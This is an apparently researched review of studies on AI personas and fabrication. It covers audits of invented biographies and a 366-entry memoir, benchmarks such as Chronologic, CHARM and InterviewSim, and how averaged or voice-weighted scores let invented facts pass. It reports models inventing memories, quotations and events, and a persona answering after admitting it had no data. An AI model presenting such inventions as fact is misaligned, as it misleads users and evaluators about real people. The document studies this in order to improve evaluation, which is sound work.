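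An F1 of 0.93 is good, but the judges' task was much easier than fact-checking. They had to match a text to a list of known falsehoods and could not find inventions that weren't on the list. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge even though it had made four errors when writing about Monperrus.

### A memoir with 366 invented memories?

In the largest of the three audits, *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), Heather Renze examined a book of 366 first-person stories about her own life, one for each day of a leap year. Renze, an author and early employee of the note-taking company Evernote, had drafted the entries in July and August 2025 with several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. The entries average 543 words, and each draws a lesson from a personal story.

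For each entry, the models received a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for the day. As far as the surviving logs show, they did not receive Renze's memoirs. They therefore had to write hundreds of anecdotes with very little to base them on.

In July 2026, AI agents based on Claude checked the main scene in each entry against an evidence set that included two memoirs, a list of Renze's known anecdotes and 353,000 words of her published writing and talks. The evidence set left out the book and the chats that had produced it because they could not serve as independent evidence. Renze settled four difficult points herself.

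| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record confirms the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real person or setting, but an invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record to anchor the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The record shows that something in it is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Most of the verified scenes come from Renze's public career or from stories she had told publicly for years. In one, she joins Evernote as its eighth employee. The contradicted scenes include a holiday with children she doesn't have and voyages across oceans she never sailed.

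Some falsehoods came up repeatedly. Renze searched by keyword for nine of them and found matches on 31 days, but the searches overcount. A search for an invented car accident in adulthood also matched a verified entry about a real one in her teens. Renze also later confirmed that one of the nine supposed falsehoods, about her education, was true.

### What the 96.7% measures

The record did not confirm the scene on 354 of the 366 days, a share (96.7%) that Renze calls the verification-failure rate. She uses "fabricated" only for the 19 days when the record contradicted the scene, because a scene missing from her memoirs may still have happened. This distinction is right for an incomplete record, but the rubric blurs it by calling the scene in a weak entry "invented", which the record usually can't show.

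If the record were the only evidence, the other 335 days would mostly be undecided. Even the 19 contradicted days aren't all inventions. One entry put Renze's first keynote speech in Antarctica, which looks like a wrong place for a real event. From the record alone, the share of days with an invented scene could be anywhere from about 5%, or slightly less, to 97%.

Most of the unconfirmed scenes are still very likely inventions. The models had not seen the memoirs, so they could describe a real private moment only by drawing on the sample entries, the chats or their training data, or by a lucky guess. Renze could presumably have checked many of the scenes from memory, as Monperrus did with his biographies. She calls a blind check by a human the obvious next step.

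### Rating the same days again

Two more raters, from a different model family than the auditor, each judged a random sample of 60 days. Their verdicts on whether the record confirmed the scene matched the auditor's 95.0% and 98.3% of the time. But a rater who marked every scene unconfirmed without reading the entries would have scored exactly the same, because the auditor had confirmed so few. The new raters' own findings support the 96.7% figure better, since they found only two confirmed scenes in one sample and none in the other.

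Agreement on all four verdicts was lower, at 63.3% and 81.7%, with Cohen's kappas of 0.39 and 0.57. Most disagreements were about whether a scene was weak or unverified. For example, the entry for 22 January says that Renze worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote. She did work there, but no source mentions the hours, so the auditor marked the scene as unverified. Both new raters marked it as weak because the employer was real. The rubric doesn't define a "setting", so either verdict is defensible.

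This boundary matters for Renze's description of the failure as "grounded drift", in which a model starts from real people and places and makes up the rest. She reports that "weak" was the largest category in the original audit and both new ratings, though for one new rater it tied with "unverified" at 26 days each. In a later round, another rater, who saw only short excerpts from the record, marked 43 of 60 original entries "unverified" and only 16 "weak". Grounded drift clearly happened, but the ratings don't establish how often.

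The 5.2% figure is also less certain than it looks. One of the new raters found six contradicted days in its sample, while the auditor had found two in the same sample, and they had only one day in common.

### Newer models, with and without the record

In August 2026, Renze had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 write new entries for 60 of the days from the same template, sample entries and quotations. In another run, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her writings, with instructions to use only corroborated material and to say when it didn't know. New raters then judged all the entries without knowing which system had written them. Renze had discarded an earlier round of ratings because the AI agent that produced them had also generated the entries.

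| Entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Verification failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 originals | 1 | 16 | 43 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 59 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 14 | 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with excerpts | 10 | 26 | 24 | 83.3% |

Without the excerpts, the newer models had little chance of doing better, because the request still called for a personal story and supplied almost no information about the person. A model could have avoided inventing a story by writing a general reflection, but the raters had instructions to mark an entry as unverified if it asserted nothing checkable, so a reflection would have failed just as an invented story would.

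The excerpts did help, since a fall from 100% to 83.3% is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0013). However, a simple program chose the excerpts by taking up to six keywords from the day's quotation and finding the lines in Renze's writings that contained the most of them. A quotation about courage might bring up any passage containing the word "courage", whether or not it described an event. The result applies only to this crude search with one model, and a better search might help more.

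The raters also had only excerpts, chosen by a similar search, so they could easily have missed the source for a true scene. The 50 failures could include inventions, true scenes whose source the search missed, and entries with no checkable story. The raters marked none of the 240 entries as contradicted, probably because a few short passages can rarely disprove anything. The experiment therefore can't show whether the excerpts reduced the kind of falsehood behind the 5.2%.

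Renze is open about the other weaknesses. She is both the subject and the author, and language models assigned nearly all the verdicts. A language model also drafted an earlier version of the paper, which wrongly described the verdicts as entirely human work, and an outside reviewer caught the error. Renze has published the verdict for each day but shares the entries only on request, to avoid spreading false stories about herself. Readers can repeat her arithmetic from the public files but would need the entries to recheck the verdicts.

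### Why the results differ so widely

| | Coghlan and colleagues | Monperrus | Renze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Twelve questions, two of them in character | A biography | A personal story for each day |
| Unit | Word | Error | Main scene of an entry |
| Checker | Researchers who had studied the subject | The subject | Language models, with four rulings by the subject |
| Result | 48% of words fake for ChatGPT 3.5 | From 0 to at least 10 errors per model | 96.7% not confirmed, 5.2% contradicted |

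The unit of counting alone can change a result greatly. Monperrus would probably have counted ChatGPT's 165-word letter as one error, and Renze's auditor would probably have counted it as one failed scene.

The request probably matters even more. Several of the models that made no errors about Monperrus may have left out whatever they didn't know, which a biography allows. A model that has to produce a personal story every day would fail the task if it left out the story. Renze's figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot would invent something in reply to an ordinary question. It is more relevant to personas, because users often ask them for memories and anecdotes.

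The subjects also left different amounts of text for a model to learn from. Randell and colleagues think models invent most where information is scarce. The theory of facts that appear only once in training supports this, but none of the three audits tests it, which would require asking the same questions about obscure and well-documented people. Monperrus, a researcher with years of publications online, has left far more text than most people, though he considers himself representative of "average individuals" because he isn't widely known.

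An audit of one life can reveal kinds of invention that a list of standard questions would miss, such as a made-up hobby. It can also compare models on the same request. It can't provide a fabrication rate for people in general, however many answers it includes. Renze's 95% confidence interval of 94.4% to 98.1% covers only chance variation between days in one book. If the correlation between entries about the same person were 0.1, her 366 entries would provide about as much evidence about people in general as ten independent ones. Ten entries about each of 50 people would provide as much as about 260 independent ones.

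Soon after the Ludgate experiment, Randell (2023) asked in *On the Merits of ChatGPT and the like as Historian's Assistants* whether its result was typical, and called for a statistically valid evaluation. Such a study would also need new subjects from time to time. Monperrus's paper prints his real year of birth and doctoral supervisor beside the wrong ones, so a later model could learn the answers and do better on his test without getting better at describing other people.

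## How persona quality is measured

The three audits checked whether answers were true, not whether they sounded like the person. Persona quality needs other tests, and researchers usually score its components separately.

### Style and substance in Chronologic

Nobody alive grew up speaking the English of 1876, so readers today can't reliably judge an imitation of it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses old books as the standard of comparison. The researchers wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, novels and textbooks. Each question comes with a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a history of Indian education by the nationalist Baman Das Basu. The researchers avoided famous authors because the models might have memorised their work.

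Some questions ask for a fact or a calculation. Others ask the model to fill a gap in a passage, write dialogue for a character in a novel, or write a few sentences that could have appeared in a particular book. The researchers trained two small models to score the style of the answers and used larger models to judge the substance.

One style model estimates when someone wrote a text. It learned from 66,000 passages dating from the 1700s to the 2020s and gives a probability for each decade. Its error averages about 17 years even on real passages, so the researchers don't use its estimates directly. They rank each answer among real passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. If a model writes like the period, its answers should spread evenly through that ranking. The score is:

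date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, *W* − *W₀*) / (0.5 − *W₀*))

*W* is the distance between the answers' spread and an even spread, and *W₀* is the average distance for same-sized samples of real passages. If every answer sounded more modern than all the real passages, *W* would be 0.5 and the score would be zero.

The other style model is a classifier that distinguishes real passages from language models' imitations. It correctly classified about 88% of passages outside its training data. The researchers use a similar ranking to turn its outputs into an "authenticity" score.

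Both models can detect differences that a reader would miss. For example, a medical textbook of 1888 says "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern model called the heartbeat the "primary driver" of blood flow. Every word of the modern version existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the substance. It sees the model's answer beside the real one, without labels, and the answer passes if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, have a range of acceptable answers. For these, Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answer with real passages and with several weaker alternatives, two at a time and in both orders. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, converts the wins and losses into a strength *θ* for each answer:

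P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*θ*(B) − *θ*(A)))

The researchers then convert the strengths to a scale on which real passages average 0.90. In one test, GPT-4o was asked to answer as an American army engineer might have in 1861 whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore ones. It wrote that the two would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and scored 0.16. The answer probably scored low because it shows hindsight: an engineer in 1861 could not have been so sure that rifled guns would win.

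Six people also judged 90 pairs of answers, many of them deliberately difficult. The scoring system agreed with them on the better answer 69% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (67%). That level of agreement is not very high on the hard cases.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
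| Talkie-1930 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

Talkie-1930 is a model trained from scratch on text from before about 1930. Its style fits the period fairly well, but its answers are poor. A base version of Talkie did much better when the researchers compared only the probabilities that each open model assigned to several ready-made answers. It gave the real answer the highest probability on 39.5% of the gap-filling questions, compared with 10.8% for the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. Talkie has learned the language of the period but follows instructions poorly.

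Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on just 340 period questions and answers raised both style scores steeply and improved the model's writing in context. But its gap-filling score fell by 27 points and its knowledge score by six, although the smaller drop could be chance. Anyone who judged the two versions by style alone would have missed these losses. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the authenticity score much weight because fine-tuning raises it so easily.

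GPT-6 Astra's prose matches the right decade almost perfectly, but the classifier still tends to label it machine-written. The researchers say recent models exaggerate whatever now seems old-fashioned, putting "thee" and "thou" into novels where nobody would have said them and making women too pious.

Neither style model checks facts, and in the writing tasks the judge assesses whether an answer fits the context without verifying individual claims. The judge might even favour inventions. In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to find the impostors among four passages about sleeves, supposedly from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It correctly rejected one passage for containing "not one fabric, not one trade name". Looking for such details is a good test of fashion writing, but a judge that applied the same test to a persona's memories would prefer a dinner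 with named guests to an honest "I don't recall", whether or not the guests were there.

### Perplexity and the fool rate

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It comes from the probability of the whole text, adjusted for its length of *n* tokens:

perplexity = P(*w₁*, …, *wₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones.

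Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, used perplexity to test personas of real officials. They fine-tuned three open models on transcripts from an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. Some of the transcripts had tags giving the purpose of each remark, such as proposing a motion. They then measured how well the models predicted real remarks left out of the training data.

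The reported 67% fall in average perplexity, from 20.37 to 6.64, compares untrained models without tags to fine-tuned models with them. Fine-tuning alone roughly halved perplexity, from 20.37 to 10.31 without tags and from 14.37 to 6.64 with them.

*Point of Order* and *ParliaBench* use perplexity for nearly opposite tests. In *Point of Order*, a low score means that the persona model predicts the real speaker's words well. *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) had models write speeches for the British Parliament and computed the perplexity of those speeches under GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. A low score there means that GPT-2 predicts the generated speech well, possibly only because the speech is bland. A fluent account of a vote that never took place would also score well.

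Koniaris and colleagues also measure "party alignment". Software converts each generated speech into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the list with the average for real speeches by the same party. A generated Labour speech could closely match real ones even if it described a vote that never happened. A language model also rates qualities such as authenticity and relevance, but none of the listed measures checks the speech against the parliamentary record.

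Merrill and Srivastava's "fool rate" asks whether a remark could pass for the target speaker's. For each speaker, they trained a classifier on real remarks, half of them by that speaker and half by other people. The fool rate is:

fool rate = generated remarks that the classifier attributes to the speaker / all remarks generated for that speaker

The classifier's training data contained no machine-written remarks, so it learned only to tell one official from the others. The fool rate, despite its name, therefore doesn't measure how often the classifier mistakes a machine for a human. With tags, fine-tuning raised the fool rate of Qwen's personas from 0.36 to 0.61.

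In a stricter test, another classifier chooses which of an institution's modelled speakers made each remark. It picked the right one for 15% of the remarks by Qwen's personas before fine-tuning and 33% afterwards. Each institution had six to eight such speakers, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time, which means the classifier could hardly tell the personas apart before fine-tuning.

Merrill and Srivastava also showed crowdworkers two short excerpts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was human. The workers chose correctly about 45% of the time, but they saw only four remarks from each conversation and had no records to consult. In one simulated school board meeting, the persona of a real board member mentions several families who were exposed to infection over the holidays. Neither the classifiers nor the workers could establish whether there were any such families.

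### Character

Psychologists often measure personality with a questionnaire on which people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. A language model can fill in the same questionnaire, but its answers are unstable. *InterviewSim* (Li, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Tommaso Tosato and others in which just reordering the questions shifted scores by 20% of the scale.

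*InCharacter*, which Xintao Wang and others posted in 2023 and published in 2024, replaced the questionnaire form with an interview. The researchers turned questionnaire items into open questions, had a model answer them in character, and used a second model to score the answers on the questionnaire's scales. They then compared the resulting profiles of 32 characters with people's views of those characters' personalities. For the best systems of the time, the two matched in about four cases out of five.

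Readers' impressions are a sensible standard for a fictional character's personality. But a historical figure's perceived personality comes partly from biographies, films and legend, and a model trained on the same material tends to reproduce it. Agreement therefore shows that the model matches the person's reputation. Even people who knew a historical figure could disagree, as Queen Victoria and Gladstone's wife did about Gladstone. Personality is also little help in checking claims about events, since Gladstone could have been stern and pious whether or not he dined with a particular bishop.

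Li and colleagues avoid the problem of reputation by comparing a persona with the person's own interviews. GPT-4o reads the real answers and the generated ones separately. It rates each set as low, neutral or high on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It does this five times and keeps the most frequent rating. The score is:

personality similarity = 1 − (total difference in steps across the five traits) / 10

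Low and high are two steps apart, so a persona rated neutral on every trait would score at least 50% whoever it portrayed. The instructions to GPT-4o also list personal anecdotes and using more sentences than necessary as signs of extraversion. A persona of a talkative person could therefore raise its score by making up a story.

### Limits of knowledge

A good persona also has to lack knowledge that its character would not have. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) assembled 40 real and fictional characters from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. They asked the 20 characters they classed as historical about modern things, such as smartphones, and about people or characters from a later time or a different story.

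In one example, a model playing Shakespeare has to say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. The right answer is no. In a separate run, the model has to choose from five options to say who taught her chess. It should pick "I cannot answer that question". If it picks Mr Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage, the answer is factually correct, but the researchers score it as "character hallucination".

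As in *Character-LLM*, the term covers true statements that the character couldn't know. Here it also covers false statements, because the other three options are wrong about Beth Harmon, and Shakespeare couldn't have known them anyway. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, separates the true statements from the false ones. It includes only questions about named people or characters that the model had denied knowing.

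| Model | Denied knowledge | Declined the detailed question | True answers among violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 46% |

True and false violations count equally against a model, although nearly all of Gemini's were true and about nine in ten of GPT-4o's were false. Saying that the president of the local chess club taught Beth Harmon is much closer to fabrication than correctly naming Mr Shaibel, even though the model only chose its answer from a list.

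Han and colleagues conclude that models usually identify the limits of a character's knowledge but fail to stay within them. When they put the same question to models playing Beth Harmon or another target character, five of the six models repeated the true answer in at least 78% of cases.

The wording of the test may account for some of this. The prompt tells the model to select "the correct answer" and also to choose what the character would most likely say, and for Shakespeare these are different options. GPT-5.5 denied knowledge and then answered anyway on 87.8% of the questions about named people and characters, but on only 4.5% of those about modern things. In the paper's examples, the smartphone question is about Shakespeare's own habits, while the chess question is about a fact concerning someone else, which makes it easier to mistake for an ordinary quiz question.

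Earlier turns in a conversation also affect how often a model declines to answer. GPT-4o declined 10.4% of the questions about named people and characters when they were asked on their own, but 80.6% when it had just said in the same conversation that it didn't know the person. Han and colleagues caution that the model may have been staying consistent with its earlier "no".

Some of the boundaries are questionable. The historical characters include the film boxer Rocky Balboa, who is expected never to have heard of a smartphone, even though his later films are set when smartphones existed. *Chronologic* has 62 similar questions with firmer dates. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. The correct answer is "insufficient information", because nobody had such an antenna until the 1940s.

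*CHARM* does not test what a character says about his own life. A model playing Shakespeare that declined every question about smartphones and Beth Harmon would get a perfect score even if it invented a quarrel with Christopher Marlowe.

### What the person actually said

*InterviewSim* comes closest to testing that. Li and colleagues collected 23,536 interview transcripts of 1,000 public figures and split them into about 671,000 questions and answers. They gave models material from the oldest 80% of each person's interviews and tested them on questions from the most recent 20%. GPT-4.1 played the person, and GPT-4o did most of the judging.

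Personality similarity is one of four measures. The second rates from 1 to 5 how closely an answer's content matches the person's real answer. The third, the contradiction rate, is the share of answers that conflict with a summary of facts drawn from the person's test interviews. The fourth is a multiple-choice test of facts from the interviews, in which the model must answer every question.

The main comparison covers 30,355 questions to 100 people with especially long interview records.

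| Material given to GPT-4.1 | Content similarity | Contradiction rate | Personality similarity | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 3.26 | 7.32% | 71.0% | 86.0% |
| Wikipedia profile | 3.30 | 6.42% | 67.8% | 86.0% |
| 100 most relevant past answers | 3.50 | 6.27% | 78.4% | – |
| 100 past answers in date order | 3.23 | 6.18% | 74.8% | 87.3% |
| 500 past answers in date order | 3.30 | 5.70% | 75.6% | 88.5% |
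| 1,000 past answers in date order | 3.33 | 5.72% | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Li and colleagues see a trade-off between retrieving the most relevant answers, which gave the best content and personality scores, and supplying answers in date order, which gave fewer contradictions. They suggest that retrieval brings together fragments of different interviews, which the model has to connect for itself, whereas date order keeps related facts together.

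The figures support this only weakly. With 100 past answers each, the two methods' contradiction rates differ by 0.09 percentage points, or about 27 answers out of 30,355. The date-order method has a clearer advantage only when it uses five or ten times as many past answers. The researchers didn't run the multiple-choice test on the retrieval method, so that test can't be used to compare the two.

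The Wikipedia profile is a better example of a trade-off. It reduced contradictions but made the persona less like the person, perhaps because the model picked up an encyclopedic tone. The loss was small, about a third of a step on one trait per person.

Contradictions were more common when the researchers tested all 1,000 people. The rate was 9.00% with the name only, 8.48% with a Wikipedia profile and 8.53% with 100 answers in date order. The interviews no longer had an advantage over Wikipedia on this measure, although they still produced better personality scores.

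Questions about basic facts such as age, family and education were the hardest, with contradictions above 17% for every method, compared with less than 3.5% for questions about values. A persona can therefore express someone's beliefs well and still be unreliable about basic facts of their life.

### Which scores can detect an invention

| Measure | Check for invented details |
|---|---|
| Date fidelity, authenticity, perplexity, fool rate | None |
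| Personality similarity | None, and an invented anecdote may raise the score |
| *CHARM* | None for the character's own life |
| *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions | Indirect: a made-up answer fails, but so does a wrong date |
| *InterviewSim*'s multiple choice | Indirect: the model can only choose from the errors on offer |
| Content similarity | Weak: the judge penalises missing or contradictory content, not additions |
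| Contradiction rate | Partial: it catches inventions that conflict with the summary |

The contradiction rate is the most direct of these checks, and it catches some inventions. One interviewee planned to celebrate a milestone birthday with hundreds of friends, but the persona described a quiet dinner with family and a few close friends, which GPT-4o marked as a contradiction. GPT-4o also marks distorted numbers and reversed opinions as contradictions, so the rate doesn't measure fabrication alone.

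Its larger weakness is that it misses inventions that the summary can't confirm or contradict. GPT-4o is instructed to label an answer "neutral" if the summary doesn't cover the subject, and to prefer that label when in doubt. If a persona invents a childhood dog and the summary never mentions pets, the answer is neutral and doesn't count as a contradiction. A method can therefore lower its contradiction rate by inventing only what the summary leaves out. To find those inventions, a checker would have to compare each claim in the neutral answers with a fuller record.

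## Why a persona can pass conversation tests and still invent facts

In an interaction test, raters converse with a chatbot and score it, usually on fluency, consistency and staying in character, without checking each claim against sources. A persona that invents facts can still do well. Many tests average accuracy with other qualities, so a high score for voice offsets a low one for accuracy. Raters respond strongly to manner, and few know the portrayed person's life well enough to notice an invention. Ordinary questions also seldom require anything the model doesn't know.

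### A high average for James Madison

In *The Foundry*, Sean Bergman (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to speak as James Madison, the fourth American president, and testing it with 36 questions. Some were about positions Madison had documented or his differences with other founders. Others asked for a private letter, raised a modern subject or tried to make the model drop the role. Claude Sonnet, acting as judge, gave each answer separate scores out of ten for voice, rhetoric, historical accuracy, fidelity to Madison's positions and staying in character.

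One answer got 8 for voice, 7 for rhetoric, 4 for historical accuracy, 6 for Madison's positions and 9 for staying in character. Its overall score was the average, 6.8. Because the five scores count equally, each point lost on accuracy lowers the average by only 0.2. An answer with 1 for accuracy and 10 for everything else would score 8.2.

An accuracy score of 4 doesn't show whether the model got dates wrong or made up events. The project's *Madison ORPO v4 Eval Analysis* (2026) identifies what the model made up in two other answers. When asked about Madison's letters to Edward Coles, his former secretary, who had freed the people he enslaved, the model made up diary entries and quotations. That answer scored 5.8. The other question was about Billey, whom Madison enslaved but described as deserving the liberty for which the revolution was fought. The model made up details of Billey's case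 that contradict the documents, and the answer scored 8 for voice and 6.4 overall.

The 36 answers averaged 8.52, and the analysis calls the model "a major success". Had both of these answers scored zero, the average would still have been 8.18, above the 5.0 that Bergman had set as the threshold for moving on to the next stage of training. His paper lists historical fabrication among the model's limitations, but a reader who saw only the average would not suspect it. His next model, built on Qwen 3, averaged 8.81 and scored lowest on the same two questions.

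These figures come from one developer's work on one historical figure, and no historian or human rater has assessed the answers. The judge compared them with a rubric and a written description of Madison, so it could have missed inventions that neither document covers. The scoring also had faults:

- The judge left out the overall score for four answers, including the one that got 4 for accuracy. Bergman's program recorded these as zeros, which pulled the average down to 7.69 until he replaced them with the averages of their component scores.
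- For the other 32 answers, the judge chose its own overall score, and Bergman later found that it weighed the five components inconsistently. He switched to a fixed weighting for later models.
- A compressed copy of the same model, running on different hardware, averaged only 1.74 because it went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant.

The last of these shows how much the total depends on voice. Bergman suspects that voice also affected how the judge assessed the facts. In a short training run, he doubled the share of examples about Madison's documented positions, and the average score on core topics fell from 7.79 to 7.00. He concluded that the voice had become less consistent and that the judge treated a consistent voice as evidence of knowledge. He may be right, but the average included marks for voice, so it could have fallen even if the judge's assessment of the facts had not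 changed.

### What the *Question Time* raters judged

People rate imitations highly too. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) used 520 answers that 112 panellists gave in 2020 and 2021 on *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which an audience questions a panel of politicians and other public figures. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the same questions and the opening paragraph of each speaker's Wikipedia article, and told it to reply as that person in about 200 words.

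In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that a model had written any of them. They used five-point scales for authenticity (how likely it was that the named speaker had said the words), coherence (logical flow) and relevance (how far the answer addressed the question).

The imitations did better on all three. The table shows the size of the difference on a scale where 0 means no consistent preference and 1 means every comparison favoured the imitation.

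| Quality | Raters saw one answer | Raters saw both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Relevance | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.84 | 0.87 |

When the researchers attributed a real answer to a randomly chosen panellist, raters judged it much less authentic than either the correctly attributed answer or GPT-4 Turbo's imitation. The raters evidently had some idea of what each speaker might say, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers fitted that idea.

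None of the three ratings measures truth. Before the survey, the researchers read the imitations to make sure that they didn't name the speaker, mention a language model or explain why they couldn't answer. The researchers didn't check the factual claims, so the study can't show how many imitations contained invented facts. It found that an imitation can seem more authentic than the person's own words.

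Raters judged that the imitation and the real response differed in content in about half of the pairs, and the researchers looked closely at 50 of these. In 13 of them, the imitation took a different position from the real speaker, which suggests a rate of about 13% across all the imitations. In another 14, GPT-4 Turbo answered a question that the real speaker had dodged, while the reverse happened only twice. Some of the model's advantage in relevance may therefore have come from answering questions that the politicians had avoided. Authenticity ratings barely correlated with how closely the imitation matched what the person had said (−0.16).

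The panellists also used "I think" and similar phrases far more often than the imitations did. The raters didn't penalize the model for leaving these phrases out, but without them it is harder for a reader to separate fact from opinion.

The comparison was uneven because the panellists were speaking live on television and the model was writing. Herbold told 404 Media (*Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*) that he had therefore expected the imitations to be more coherent, but he found their authenticity ratings "really surprising". Pairs of raters agreed only modestly. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and newer ones are probably at least as convincing.

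### The chance that a rater notices

Alyson Klein caught the Obama chatbot inventing facts because she had covered his education policy for years. Most people who test a persona know much less about its subject, so they are likely to miss more of its inventions.

Suppose that each answer contains an invention with probability *p*, and that a rater notices an invention with probability *q*. The rater then objects to an answer with probability *pq*. If the persona passes whenever the rater objects to none of its *n* answers, then

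P(pass) = (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

Take a persona that invents something in one answer out of five (*p* = 0.2) and a conversation of 20 answers.

| | Rater notices 10% of inventions | Rater notices 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 67% | 2% |
| Answers with an invention, on average, in a conversation that passes | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Answers needed for a 95% chance of an objection | 149 | 16 |

Before the test, the expected number of answers containing an invented fact is four. If the persona passes with the less knowledgeable rater, the expected number is still 3.7, so the pass is almost no evidence that the persona is truthful. A pass with the expert is much better evidence, although the expert may well have missed one invented fact.

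The formula assumes that answers are independent and that *p* and *q* stay the same, but neither assumption is realistic. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants looked for correct information after a chatbot had given them a wrong answer. Their success varied from person to person and even more from question to question, though the researchers attributed much of the variation between questions to a single question that nearly everybody found hard. People who trusted chatbots more did worse, and so did those who considered themselves familiar with the subject.

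Variation of this kind generally makes it easier for a persona to pass. Suppose one rater in nine is an expert who notices 90% of inventions, while the other eight notice none. Raters still notice 10% on average, but the persona's chance of passing with a randomly chosen rater rises from 67% to 89%. Clustered inventions have a similar effect, because some conversations contain many and others none. The formula also leaves out raters who object to true statements, which would make a persona fail more often without making the test better at finding inventions.

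No study has measured *q* for invented details about historical figures, but research in other subjects suggests that it is often low:

- Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, found that most learners struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors, even with reading materials and the internet. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, the study had 177 participants, and the researchers had planted the errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics.
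- Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators look for factual errors in chatbots' medical answers. The annotators often missed errors that medical experts or fact-checkers later confirmed. A model judge found some of the missed errors but overlooked others that the annotators had caught.
- People generally overestimate how accurate language models are, according to research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers at UC Irvine (2025).

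The annotators' results are the most worrying of these for persona tests, because finding errors was their task. Someone rating a conversation for charm and consistency isn't looking for errors, and a first-person anecdote gives them little reason to start. Few people can check a Gladstone persona's account of a dinner the way a learner can check a statistics answer by reworking the problem.

Adding more raters helps only if they know different things. If each of ten raters independently noticed 10% of invented facts, at least one would notice a given invented fact 65% of the time. If all ten had learned about the person from the same film, the other nine would notice very few invented facts that the first had missed.

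### A question with no answer in the data

Most conversations with a historical persona stay close to what made the person famous, which is also what the model's training data covers most. Bergman found that the questions his Madison persona answered worst mostly required Madison's documented words, and reasoning in his manner wasn't enough. A test of broad questions about liberty and government would have missed much of the problem.

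In *You Always Get an Answer*, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) tested two personas with a question that neither had the information to answer. They built the personas, Linda and Mark, from a Pew Research survey of about 10,000 Americans on their attitudes to AI. Each persona represented a group of respondents with similar views, and its software retrieved relevant survey results before it replied. The researchers gave 54 people seven questions to investigate. One was how the persona felt about using generative AI to write social media posts. The survey hadn't covered this, so the correct choice on the answer sheet was "No answer".

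By the researchers' count, the persona gave a plausible but unfounded answer to 28 of the 54 users.

| What the persona did | Users | Users who then answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an unfounded answer | 28 | 16 (57%) |
| Gave no unfounded answer | 26 | 1 (4%) |

How long people had used chatbots or personas made no detectable difference to whether they got the question right, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

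Users did better when the persona admitted that it had no data on the subject. Of the 39 users who saw this admission, 6 answered wrongly, compared with 11 of the 15 who didn't. In 14 cases, however, the persona said it had no data and then gave a plausible but unfounded answer anyway. Several users complained about these long replies, and one said that a sentence and a half would have been enough.

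Kaate and colleagues call all 28 answers hallucinations, but many wouldn't count as invented details. In the examples they print, the persona quotes survey percentages on related subjects, such as how far people trust social media companies to identify false information. Those figures may well be correct, but the persona presents them as though they answered the question. The 52% is therefore not a fabrication rate, and it comes from one question to one system whose personas weren't real people.

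The result is more useful for designing tests. The other six questions all had answers in the survey, so they couldn't show what the persona did when there was no answer. The researchers could be certain that the seventh had none, because the survey was the persona's whole record. With a real person, someone first has to establish that a question has no answer.

### When the persona and the rater know the same story

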